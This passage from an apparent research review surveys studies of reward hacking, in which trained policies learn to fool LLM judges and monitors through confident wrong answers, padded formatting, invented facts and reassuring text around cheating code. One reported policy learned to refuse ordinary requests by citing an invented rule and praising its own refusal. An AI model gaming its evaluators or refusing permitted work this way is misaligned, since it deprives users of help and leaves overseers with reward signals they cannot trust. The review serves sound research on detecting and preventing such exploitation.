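where A is the judge's AUC on the policy's answers and s is the share of held-out problems that the policy solves at the start. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, A is 0.844 and s is 0.33, which gives a lead of 2.40. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, A is 0.873 and s is 0.61, which gives 1.49. The 7-billion-parameter judge is more skilled but has the smaller lead.

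Wang recorded when and how far each policy fooled its judge. The onset is the first training step at which the fooled fraction, the share of the judge's remaining room for error that training has used up, reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive measurements. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Before running any experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, he chose two comparisons in which skill and lead point in opposite directions:

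| Comparison | Policy | Qwen judge | Judge's lead | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Steps to 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.65 |

Both times, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner and more deeply. In the first comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion one. If the lead set the pace, it should have lasted at least as long. (The original plan used the threshold of 0.5. Wang added 0.3 later, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's plateau lay just below 0.5.)

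The results across all 12 pairings lean the same way but are less conclusive. The plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled more skilled judges less deeply. Its correlation with the lead was −0.30, and the interval includes zero. The onset at 0.3 had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the lead, and both intervals include zero. Wang couldn't show statistically that AUC predicts either outcome better than the lead does, because the two measures overlap. The lead is a transformation of AUC minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies.

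#### The same judge with a larger policy

Tripling the policy's size under the same judge didn't clearly deepen the exploitation. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the plateau was 0.82 for the smaller policy and 0.65 for the larger one. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.37 for the smaller policy and 0.41 for the larger one, but that difference disappears once correct answers that the checking software misread no longer count as wrong.

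Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took slightly longer than the smaller one to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, both policies took about equally long to reach 0.3, but the larger policy reached 0.5 sooner, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never reached 0.5.

However, the fooled fraction leaves out an advantage that a more capable policy has before any training against the judge. At that point, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 22% of the larger one's, and the other judges that faced both policies showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues also found that errors by stronger models are harder to detect. The judge's initial mistakes matter to anyone who plans to use it, even though training didn't cause them.

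#### Differences between families of judges

Within each family, the policies fooled the larger judge to a lesser extent, although the evidence for OLMo 2 is borderline. But judges of similar size differed widely across families. Against the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the plateau was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge. The OLMo 2 judge did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

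AUC explains only part of this. It ranks those three judges in the right order, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had plateaus of 0.82 and 0.67 despite having almost the same AUC (0.844 and 0.842).

The wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes in confident prose. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of them. In 127, the first error was a wrong approach, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 a misread quantity. In the Qwen runs, arithmetic slips made up about the same share of accepted wrong answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the policies don't seem to have targeted the weaker judge's poor arithmetic.

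#### How much the experiment can show

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, his larger policy improved, but the smaller one gained only 0.022, which is within the margin of error. So the smaller policy's failure to improve under the 7-billion-parameter judge is not evidence against that judge. But this doesn't explain the drops under the weakest judges, where the same policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 0.02 with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge.

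In the only pairing with a judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B lasted about as long against the 1.5-billion-parameter policy as a Qwen2.5 judge of the policy's own size did, or slightly longer. The policy fooled both judges almost completely, with plateaus of 0.98 and 0.97, so the smaller judge had little room to do worse. The smaller judge also came from a newer family and solved almost as many of the problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%), so it was not much weaker. Google DeepMind researchers trained a policy against a judge that was weaker than the policy, and making the judge even weaker sped up the hacking. Either the judge's lower skill or the wider gap between it and the policy could explain that.

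Wang's results cover one task, one judging prompt, very small policies, and judges that didn't reason before answering. He also chose several measures after seeing some of the results, including the plateau. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, and he checked the figures and the text.

### A small policy that fooled GPT-4o

A judge can have a large advantage over the policy and still be exploited. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental example from a project on teaching models to abstain from unanswerable questions. The project trained four models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each on four mixtures of rewards. In some of these mixtures, GPT-4o judged answers to HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts, and it saw the correct reference answer each time.

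One of the 16 runs went wrong. Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, didn't improve for about 400 steps. Its judged accuracy then jumped from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it hadn't trained on. In a later check on 150 of those questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. On HotpotQA, the figures were 50.7% and 16.0%.

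The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and a "Key context" section, often filled with invented material. Su tested whether the formatting was responsible by having GPT-4o reformat answers from several models without changing their content. This raised the other models' scores by 7 to 13 percentage points but lowered the exploiting policy's score on HotpotQA by 4 points. The increases were larger when a stronger OpenAI model did the reformatting, so the reformatters may also have improved some answers, despite their instructions.

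GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent. In five rounds of judging, it gave 95 to 97% of the answers the same grade every time, so taking the majority verdict across rounds would hardly have helped.

Simonds and colleagues based much of their optimism on GPT-4o's resistance to a 7-billion-parameter policy. Here a smaller policy fooled GPT-4o even though the judge could see the correct answer. The larger Qwen3-8B, trained with the same reward, didn't find the exploit, and GPT-4o marked only 4% of its SimpleQA answers as correct. Whether a policy finds an exploit like this may depend more on which habits it happens to try than on its size.

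A test in *Which Loopholes Get Found* supports this reading. The researchers built a judge that accepted any answer without a box around it. A policy that had first received examples of this flaw began to exploit it at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. A policy that hadn't received examples produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

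Su later replaced the long, detailed judging prompt with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the answer matches the correct one. Over many further runs, the exploit didn't return. Since it had appeared in only one run out of 16, its absence is modest evidence that the new prompt works. Still, the result complicates Tufa Labs' finding that the most explicit prompt was the safest.

### Growing the policy, the judge or both

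On the first reading of "faster", only the policy grows. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that a panel of three much stronger models unanimously rejected. At all three policy sizes, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

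Along with the results of Gao and colleagues and of Wang, this suggests that a larger policy doesn't usually exploit a fixed judge more deeply. The main reason to think it may exploit the judge sooner is the early peak that Raychev and colleagues observed. Longer training also favours the policy, so a developer who moves to a larger policy shouldn't assume that the old stopping point is still safe.

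The evidence is more consistent when only the judge is made larger. Better judges reduced exploitation in every study that varied the judge, with the partial exception of the reasoning judges in creative writing. The benefit can also be larger than an ordinary accuracy test suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, before training and about seven times as many during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of new credits on medical questions, and that share didn't rise.

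A larger judge mostly delays exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that larger judges without reasoning delayed hacking and raised peak quality, but every policy trained against them eventually hacked them. A better judge also can't make up for poor instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger judge, models grading without the list of criteria preferred the answers from before training.

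For self-supervised improvement, the case that matters is when the policy and the judge grow together. Wang's two comparisons cover this case, though he didn't emphasise it. In the first, the policy triples from 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, the judge doubles from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, and the plateau falls from 0.98 to 0.65. In the second, the policy also triples, the judge slightly more than doubles, and the plateau falls from 0.82 to 0.41. The total share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, including its initial mistakes, falls from 99% to 78% in the first comparison and from 86% to 54% in the second. Detection improved relative to exploitation in both, even though the judge grew proportionally less than the policy.

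However, the judge was at least twice the policy's size throughout. The only pairing of equal size, at 1.5 billion parameters, had a plateau of 0.97. If policy size continues to make little difference, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy should fool a judge of its own size to a depth of about 0.4. None of these studies tested this.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) offer some indirect support in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with DPO and similar methods on a fixed set of human preferences, without a separate judge. The policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward model, so a larger model is in a sense both a larger policy and a larger judge. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the gold judge, the results fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found well. A model with 1 billion parameters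 overoptimised almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was much less prone to it. But the preferences came from people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts.

For small models, then, enlarging the judge and the policy together seems to favour detection. This agrees with what Hollinsworth and colleagues found when they scaled up policies, reward models and lie detectors together. The result depends on the policy's extra ability doing little to help it exploit the judge. That is plausible for Wang's policies, which fooled their judges with ordinary mistakes, but it may not hold for models that try to work out how they are being scored, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

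## Whether accuracy on a test predicts resistance in training

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of answers with known verdicts. Steady progress on benchmarks is good evidence that detection is improving if judges that score higher also resist exploitation for longer when used to train a policy. Otherwise, scores could keep rising without judges becoming harder to exploit. One judge that Raychev and colleagues tested produced a worse policy after it had become more accurate, which is some reason to doubt that accuracy predicts resistance.

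### How training changes the answers

A benchmark measures how often a judge is right about answers collected in advance. Suppose two judges each read 1,000 wrong answers. The first accepts 50, all of which leave out the same kind of step. The second accepts 100, with no pattern to its mistakes. The first judge makes half as many errors on this test, but if a policy learns to leave out that step, the judge can end up accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gives. The second judge will still accept only about 10% of wrong answers, whatever the policy learns, because its mistakes have no pattern to exploit.

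*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, also argues that a reward model can be accurate on existing answers and much less accurate on the ones that optimisation favours. A small error rate offers little protection, because a policy needs to move only a few nats from its starting distribution to make a rare kind of answer its usual one.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report such a drop in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a model to write short biographies under a reward that gave too much weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts. In a test before training, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) caught 68% of biographies with invented facts. It caught only about 30% of those the model wrote as it learned to fabricate.

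Accuracy can also fall when nobody is training against the judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) made nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The judges were trained to pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style maths problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17 to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, on answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50%. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

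Judges seem to do best on answers like those they trained on. In eight of nine cases, judges trained on the newer models' answers were less accurate on the older models' answers than on the newer ones. So the newer answers probably weren't just harder to judge, although Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are.

These losses are modest, and a developer can reduce them with more training. Singh and colleagues trained three of the old judges further on newer answers, which cut their losses on such answers from between 1.6 and 5.5 points to between 0.4 and 2.9. However, the researchers had known solutions to train on, and a developer who relies on self-supervised improvement may not. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, and the largest judge lost the most.

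In self-supervised improvement, every new policy is a newer model of this kind. A judge's score on the previous generation's answers will therefore probably be somewhat higher than its accuracy on the new policy's answers, even before the new policy has begun to learn what the judge accepts.

### Similar scores, opposite results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared judges' test scores with the results of using those judges to train policies. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of those learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before reinforcement learning.

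Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 other answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Then they trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. All the policies eventually earned close to the highest possible score from the judge they trained against, but their scores from the gold judge differed greatly:

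| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' final scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with grading criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | High |

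The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies that the gold judge scored badly. A judge less than a third its size, with agreement almost four points lower, produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. Test scores would not have helped anyone choosing among these judges predict how training would turn out.

The high scores were misleading too. The policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, so the researchers read the answers. A policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It would cite an invented rule that forbade the request, then add an assessment praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found this pattern consistently. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the gold judge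 still gave these refusals high scores.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, which was trained against a judge that compared two answers at a time and also relied on tricks, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. The other two policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so success against one gold judge doesn't always carry over to another.

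This makes apparent success hard to interpret whenever a gold judge stands in for ground truth. If the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy has almost certainly exploited the training judge. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found something that fools both. Liu and colleagues could tell which had happened only because the answers were obviously bad to a human reader. A subtler trick would have looked like a success for reasoning judges.

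Imitation probably played a part in this. The judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, so a model that learned to fool them would also have learned to fool the gold judge. The reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning led to ordinary hacking, with low gold scores. So did the reasoning judges that Raychev and colleagues used in creative writing, which also hadn't imitated a gold judge. This difference in training may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps a judge.

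### Random mistakes and learnable ones

The example of the two judges suggests that the pattern of a judge's mistakes matters as well as their number. Wong and colleagues tested this by building monitors whose mistakes have no pattern.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write programs for medium and hard coding problems in an environment with a loophole that let wrong programs pass the tests. The model earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 points whenever a monitor flagged its answer as cheating. Some runs used real monitors, either a probe or a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. Others used idealised monitors, which took the correct verdict and flipped it at random often enough to lower their accuracy to 90%, 70% or 50%. The researchers ran each setting ten times, for 400 steps each time.

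Among the idealised monitors, higher accuracy was associated with less cheating and more correct programs. The real monitors did not fit this pattern. Before training, the real judge was 86% accurate and the real probe 76%, but the idealised monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Most runs with a real monitor ended in cheating.

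Some of this could in principle come from whether the judge misses cheating or flags honest answers, rather than from the pattern of its mistakes. A cheating program that passes and compiles earns 3.5 points. With the 90% monitor, the expected penalty is 2.7 points, so cheating earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating begins, which earns it about 1.55 points on average. Subtracting 0.3 for false alarms leaves 1.25, still more than cheating earns. The real judge was 86% accurate in the test, largely because it wrongly flagged just 3.5% of honest answers, but it caught only 67% of cheating. By the same arithmetic, cheating would earn 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45, so the judge barely deterred cheating even before the policy adapted to it.

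But this can't be the whole explanation. Under the 70% monitor, cheating earns 1.40 points and an honest attempt only 0.65, a much stronger incentive to cheat than under the real judge, yet the real judge did no better than the monitor. This is probably because a policy can learn to exploit mistakes that follow a pattern. In training with the real judge, for example, reassuring explanations around the code became more common in cheating answers, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three of the runs. A policy can't do this to a monitor that errs at random, because changing its answers doesn't change the odds of an error.

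The researchers also compared four language models as judges. GLM 5.1 had the lowest accuracy of the four before training, at 85.2%, just behind Qwen3 235B. Policies trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but harmed GLM 5.1.

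This is mildly encouraging for the view that detection keeps pace. The test didn't reveal a real advantage of the more capable judges, so benchmark scores could understate progress as well as overstate it. But Wong and colleagues caution that four judges are too few to be sure. Their results also all come from one small policy that didn't reason before answering, and from loopholes that the researchers had built and could label, so they knew exactly what a monitor had missed.

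### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A policy can only learn to use a weakness that it stumbles on. *Which Loopholes Get Found*, by Xuanyi Lyu, Yuezhou Zhao and Qing Qin at Columbia University, tries to predict which weakness that will be before training starts. For each kind of bad answer, they multiply how often the policy already produces it by how often the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR},$$

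where N is the number of answers the policy writes at each training step, p̂ is the share of its answers that are of this kind, and FPR is the share of such answers that the judge accepts. The result is the number of rewards per step that this kind of answer can expect at the start.

In these experiments N was 256. If 4% of the answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 30% of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 3.1. If another kind makes up only 0.3% of the answers but the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is about 0.7. Accepting the second kind is the worse flaw in the judge, but the policy should exploit the first kind sooner.

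Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, such as stray symbols or bare claims to be correct. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced only 19 of these in 174,760 answers by itself, so they first trained it on examples. They chose how often each kind appeared so that they could separate the effects of the policy's habits from those of the judge's flaws. Then they trained the policy against seven judges in 36 runs. These judges saw the correct answer, unlike those in most of the other studies.

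In all 12 runs in which the policy exploited its judge, it started with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right kind in 6 of these runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. The policy never exploited the judge with a kind of answer whose exposure was below 1.92. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

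The researchers then recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. In four, they used a rule to fix one of the judge's weaknesses, and exposure correctly predicted the policy's new choice in three. In the other six, they trained the policy on only two kinds of bad answer, picked so that exposure gave a different prediction from the acceptance rate or from the policy's habits, and exposure was correct in all six.

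A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict what the policy would exploit. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked an exploited kind of answer above one that the policy never exploited. Exposure did so 97.4% of the time, the acceptance rate 93.7%, the policy's habits 84.7%, and the judge's overall accuracy 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The comparison involved only four judges, all highly accurate on ordinary answers, so I wouldn't conclude that accurate judges are easier to exploit. But the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, while it exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but much more likely to accept certain meaningless ones.

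Exposure describes the policy only at the start of training, so it can't be used to predict which weakness the policy will exploit next. In several runs, a second kind of answer with a higher acceptance rate later displaced the first. Measuring exposure also requires a list of the kinds of answers that might fool the judge. Stray symbols are easy to list, but the policies in Wang's experiments fooled their judges with ordinary arithmetic slips and missing steps, and the GPT-4o exploit that Su describes came from a writing style that nobody was looking for. A developer could sample a policy's wrong answers and see which kinds the judge accepts, but would need ground truth to know which answers are wrong.

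Policies also exploited their judges more often on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited its judge 7 times on hard problems and never on easy ones. This fits the large weight that GRPO gives to rare successes, since an accepted bad answer received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as it would have on an easy one. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment without any monitor, every run on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones. If this pattern holds more widely, self-supervised improvement will be more prone to exploitation where it is most useful, on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

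### Accurate marking of an incomplete list

A test can sometimes predict which judge will resist exploitation in training. Before training any policies, Mahmoud and colleagues checked how often each candidate judge agreed with the majority of a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) about whether an answer met a given criterion. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

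GPT-4o-mini, the less accurate judge, was also easier to exploit. On science questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 63 to 75% under GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 19 and 28% under GPT-OSS-120B. The ranking was the same on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained under GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

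But measuring how accurately the judges applied the criteria couldn't show what the criteria left out. The panel preferred the answers of the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of medical prompts when it graded with the list of criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared the same answers without the list. On a seven-point scale, the new policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original model's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

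The list explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A longer answer with more claims in it will satisfy more of such a list, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the length. (The comparison without the list also relies on language models, which may simply dislike long answers, and the researchers trained only one policy per setting.)

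The policy had earned better verdicts from the judge without a matching improvement in quality, even though the judge was mostly following its instructions. A judge that applied the same list of criteria more accurately wouldn't have prevented this. Benchmarks that supply their own criteria have the same limitation, because they measure whether a judge applies the criteria correctly without testing whether the criteria are the right ones.

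Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measurement that developers can use during training without a second judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the criteria, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing them. If that likelihood stops rising, the policy has stopped learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer relying on it would not have known to stop. However, the signal can't show whether the criteria are bad. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving to the last step, even though the panel, which judged without the criteria, had come to prefer the original model.

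### What to measure before training

Overall accuracy seems worth knowing when candidate judges differ widely in it. The two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared were 9 to 16 points apart in accuracy, and the more accurate one resisted exploitation far better. In Wang's experiments, policies fooled judges less deeply if the judges had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Both studies used general-purpose models not fine-tuned as judges, and Wang restricts his conclusion to such models because other researchers had seen policies exploit accurate, fine-tuned maths judges. When candidates are within a few points of each other, or have trained on data much like the test, results from Liu and colleagues and from Lyu and colleagues suggest that ranking them by accuracy predicts very little about their resistance.

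Benchmarks better predict how judges perform in a milder use, picking the best of several finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model does this. Picking the best of 16 shifts the output distribution by less than 2 nats, so the judge still scores mostly ordinary answers. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family, which a score for the reward model alone can't reflect.

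The most useful measurements involve the policy as well as the judge. Exposure has the best record so far, but it has been tested only on one small policy, using a list of known weaknesses. Wang also cites a coding study by Zhang (2026), in which an audit before training tracked the false positives that the reward later reinforced. Two studies found more exploitation on hard problems, so it also helps to check how often the policy already solves the training problems, which takes little compute. A short trial run can miss exploits that take longer to learn. Wang's policies fooled most of their judges within 100 steps, but those that fooled gpt-oss-120b took 700 or more.

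This weakens the case that rising benchmark scores show detection outpacing exploitation. A jump from 80 to 92% on a policy's own answers probably means the judge is harder to exploit, but a rise from 92 to 94% on a fixed set could come from fewer random mistakes, which policies can't learn to exploit, while the mistakes they can learn to exploit remain. To measure progress in detection, researchers would need to test each new judge on answers from policies trained against it, with correct labels from another source. Few benchmarks do this, partly because the answers go out of date when the judge changes.

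## Whether judge and policy make the same mistakes

An accurate judge can still miss many of a policy's mistakes if it makes the same ones. Suppose a policy gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, and two judges check its answers by comparing them with their own. The first judge gets only 50 problems wrong, but all 50 are among the policy's 100, and it gives the same wrong answers. It therefore accepts half of the policy's mistakes. The second judge gets 200 problems wrong, spread evenly over the whole set, so about 20 of them are among the policy's 100. If it gives the policy's wrong answer on five of those, it accepts only 5% of the policy's mistakes, even though it gets four times as many problems wrong as the first judge.

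In self-supervised improvement, the judge is the policy itself or a sibling model, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The most direct study of the consequences is Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which trained models on their own verdicts and then had other judges evaluate the results.

### A model trained on its own approval

Zhou used Qwen3 models both to answer GSM8K problems and to judge the answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. It then scored every answer without seeing the solution and learned through DPO from pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and two rounds of training.

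To create many wrong answers without changing the task, Zhou switched off the policy's normal reasoning and required it to return a final answer and brief working in a fixed format. The policy got only 21% of the problems right. With reasoning switched on, the same model solved 84% of a varied version of these problems.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that passed after training looked tidy and were shorter than those that had passed before, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou repeated the training with correctness as the reward instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's scores did not inflate, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

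The effect was less consistent in other models. When Google's Gemma 3 12B served as both policy and judge, its approval of its own answers rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, showed a weaker effect.

### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The accepted answers consist of a(1 − FNR) correct ones and (1 − a)FPR wrong ones, both as shares of all answers. The pass rate p is their sum. Subtracting the accuracy gives

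$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR} \le 1 - a.$$

The inequality holds because the false positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false negative rate can't fall below 0. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts all of them along with 74 of the 80 wrong ones. It passes 94 answers, 74 more than it should. The most it could pass in error is 80, by accepting every answer.

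The limit follows from arithmetic alone, so no experiment could violate it, but we can't use it to predict how close training will come to it. The limit depends on the policy's current accuracy. Zhou mostly uses the starting accuracy, which works because accuracy hardly changed in these runs. The limit rises when training lowers accuracy, as it did in some of Wang's runs.

| Policy and task | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
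|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, varied GSM8K problems, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | – |

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. On the maths problems, the gap was about an eighth as large with normal reasoning as without it, mainly because the policy gave far fewer wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of the remaining wrong answers, although this result comes from a single run.

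### Other judges accepted the same answers

If the policy had merely learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught its mistakes. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to four judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted early in training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
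| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel that required unanimity accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

Judges from other model families gave uneven protection. Wang's fooled fraction was 0.73 for the policy's own judge, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.17 for Llama. Size helped somewhat, with a fraction of 0.46 for the larger Qwen3-14B. The larger and unrelated judges all accepted more wrong answers than before, even though training had not rewarded the policy for fooling them.

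The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, because the other two judges also accepted nearly every wrong answer that Llama accepted. However, these shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's failure. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would still have accepted 47% of them if the judges had made their mistakes independently.

When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. Training against Llama alone left a gap of 40 points, about a third smaller than the 61-point gap when the policy judged itself on the same test problems, though Zhou counts this as a failed defence.

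### Why more judges help so little

If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent, only one wrong answer in eight gets past all three. But suppose that half of the wrong answers are persuasive, so that each judge accepts 95% of them, and half are clumsy, so that each judge accepts 5%. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall, but 43% now get past all three, because a persuasive answer does so 86% of the time.

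Training then makes the policy more persuasive, until 90% of its wrong answers are of that kind. The three-judge panel now accepts 77% of all wrong answers. Adding three similar judges lowers this only to 66%, because they look for the same signs of a good answer and so tend to accept the same bad ones. A larger panel that requires unanimity also rejects more correct answers.

Zhou proves a general version of this argument. If every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, then so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Such panels include those that decide by unanimous, majority or weighted vote. The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same kind of plausibility, so it doesn't apply to a panel that includes, for example, a judge that runs the program it is assessing.

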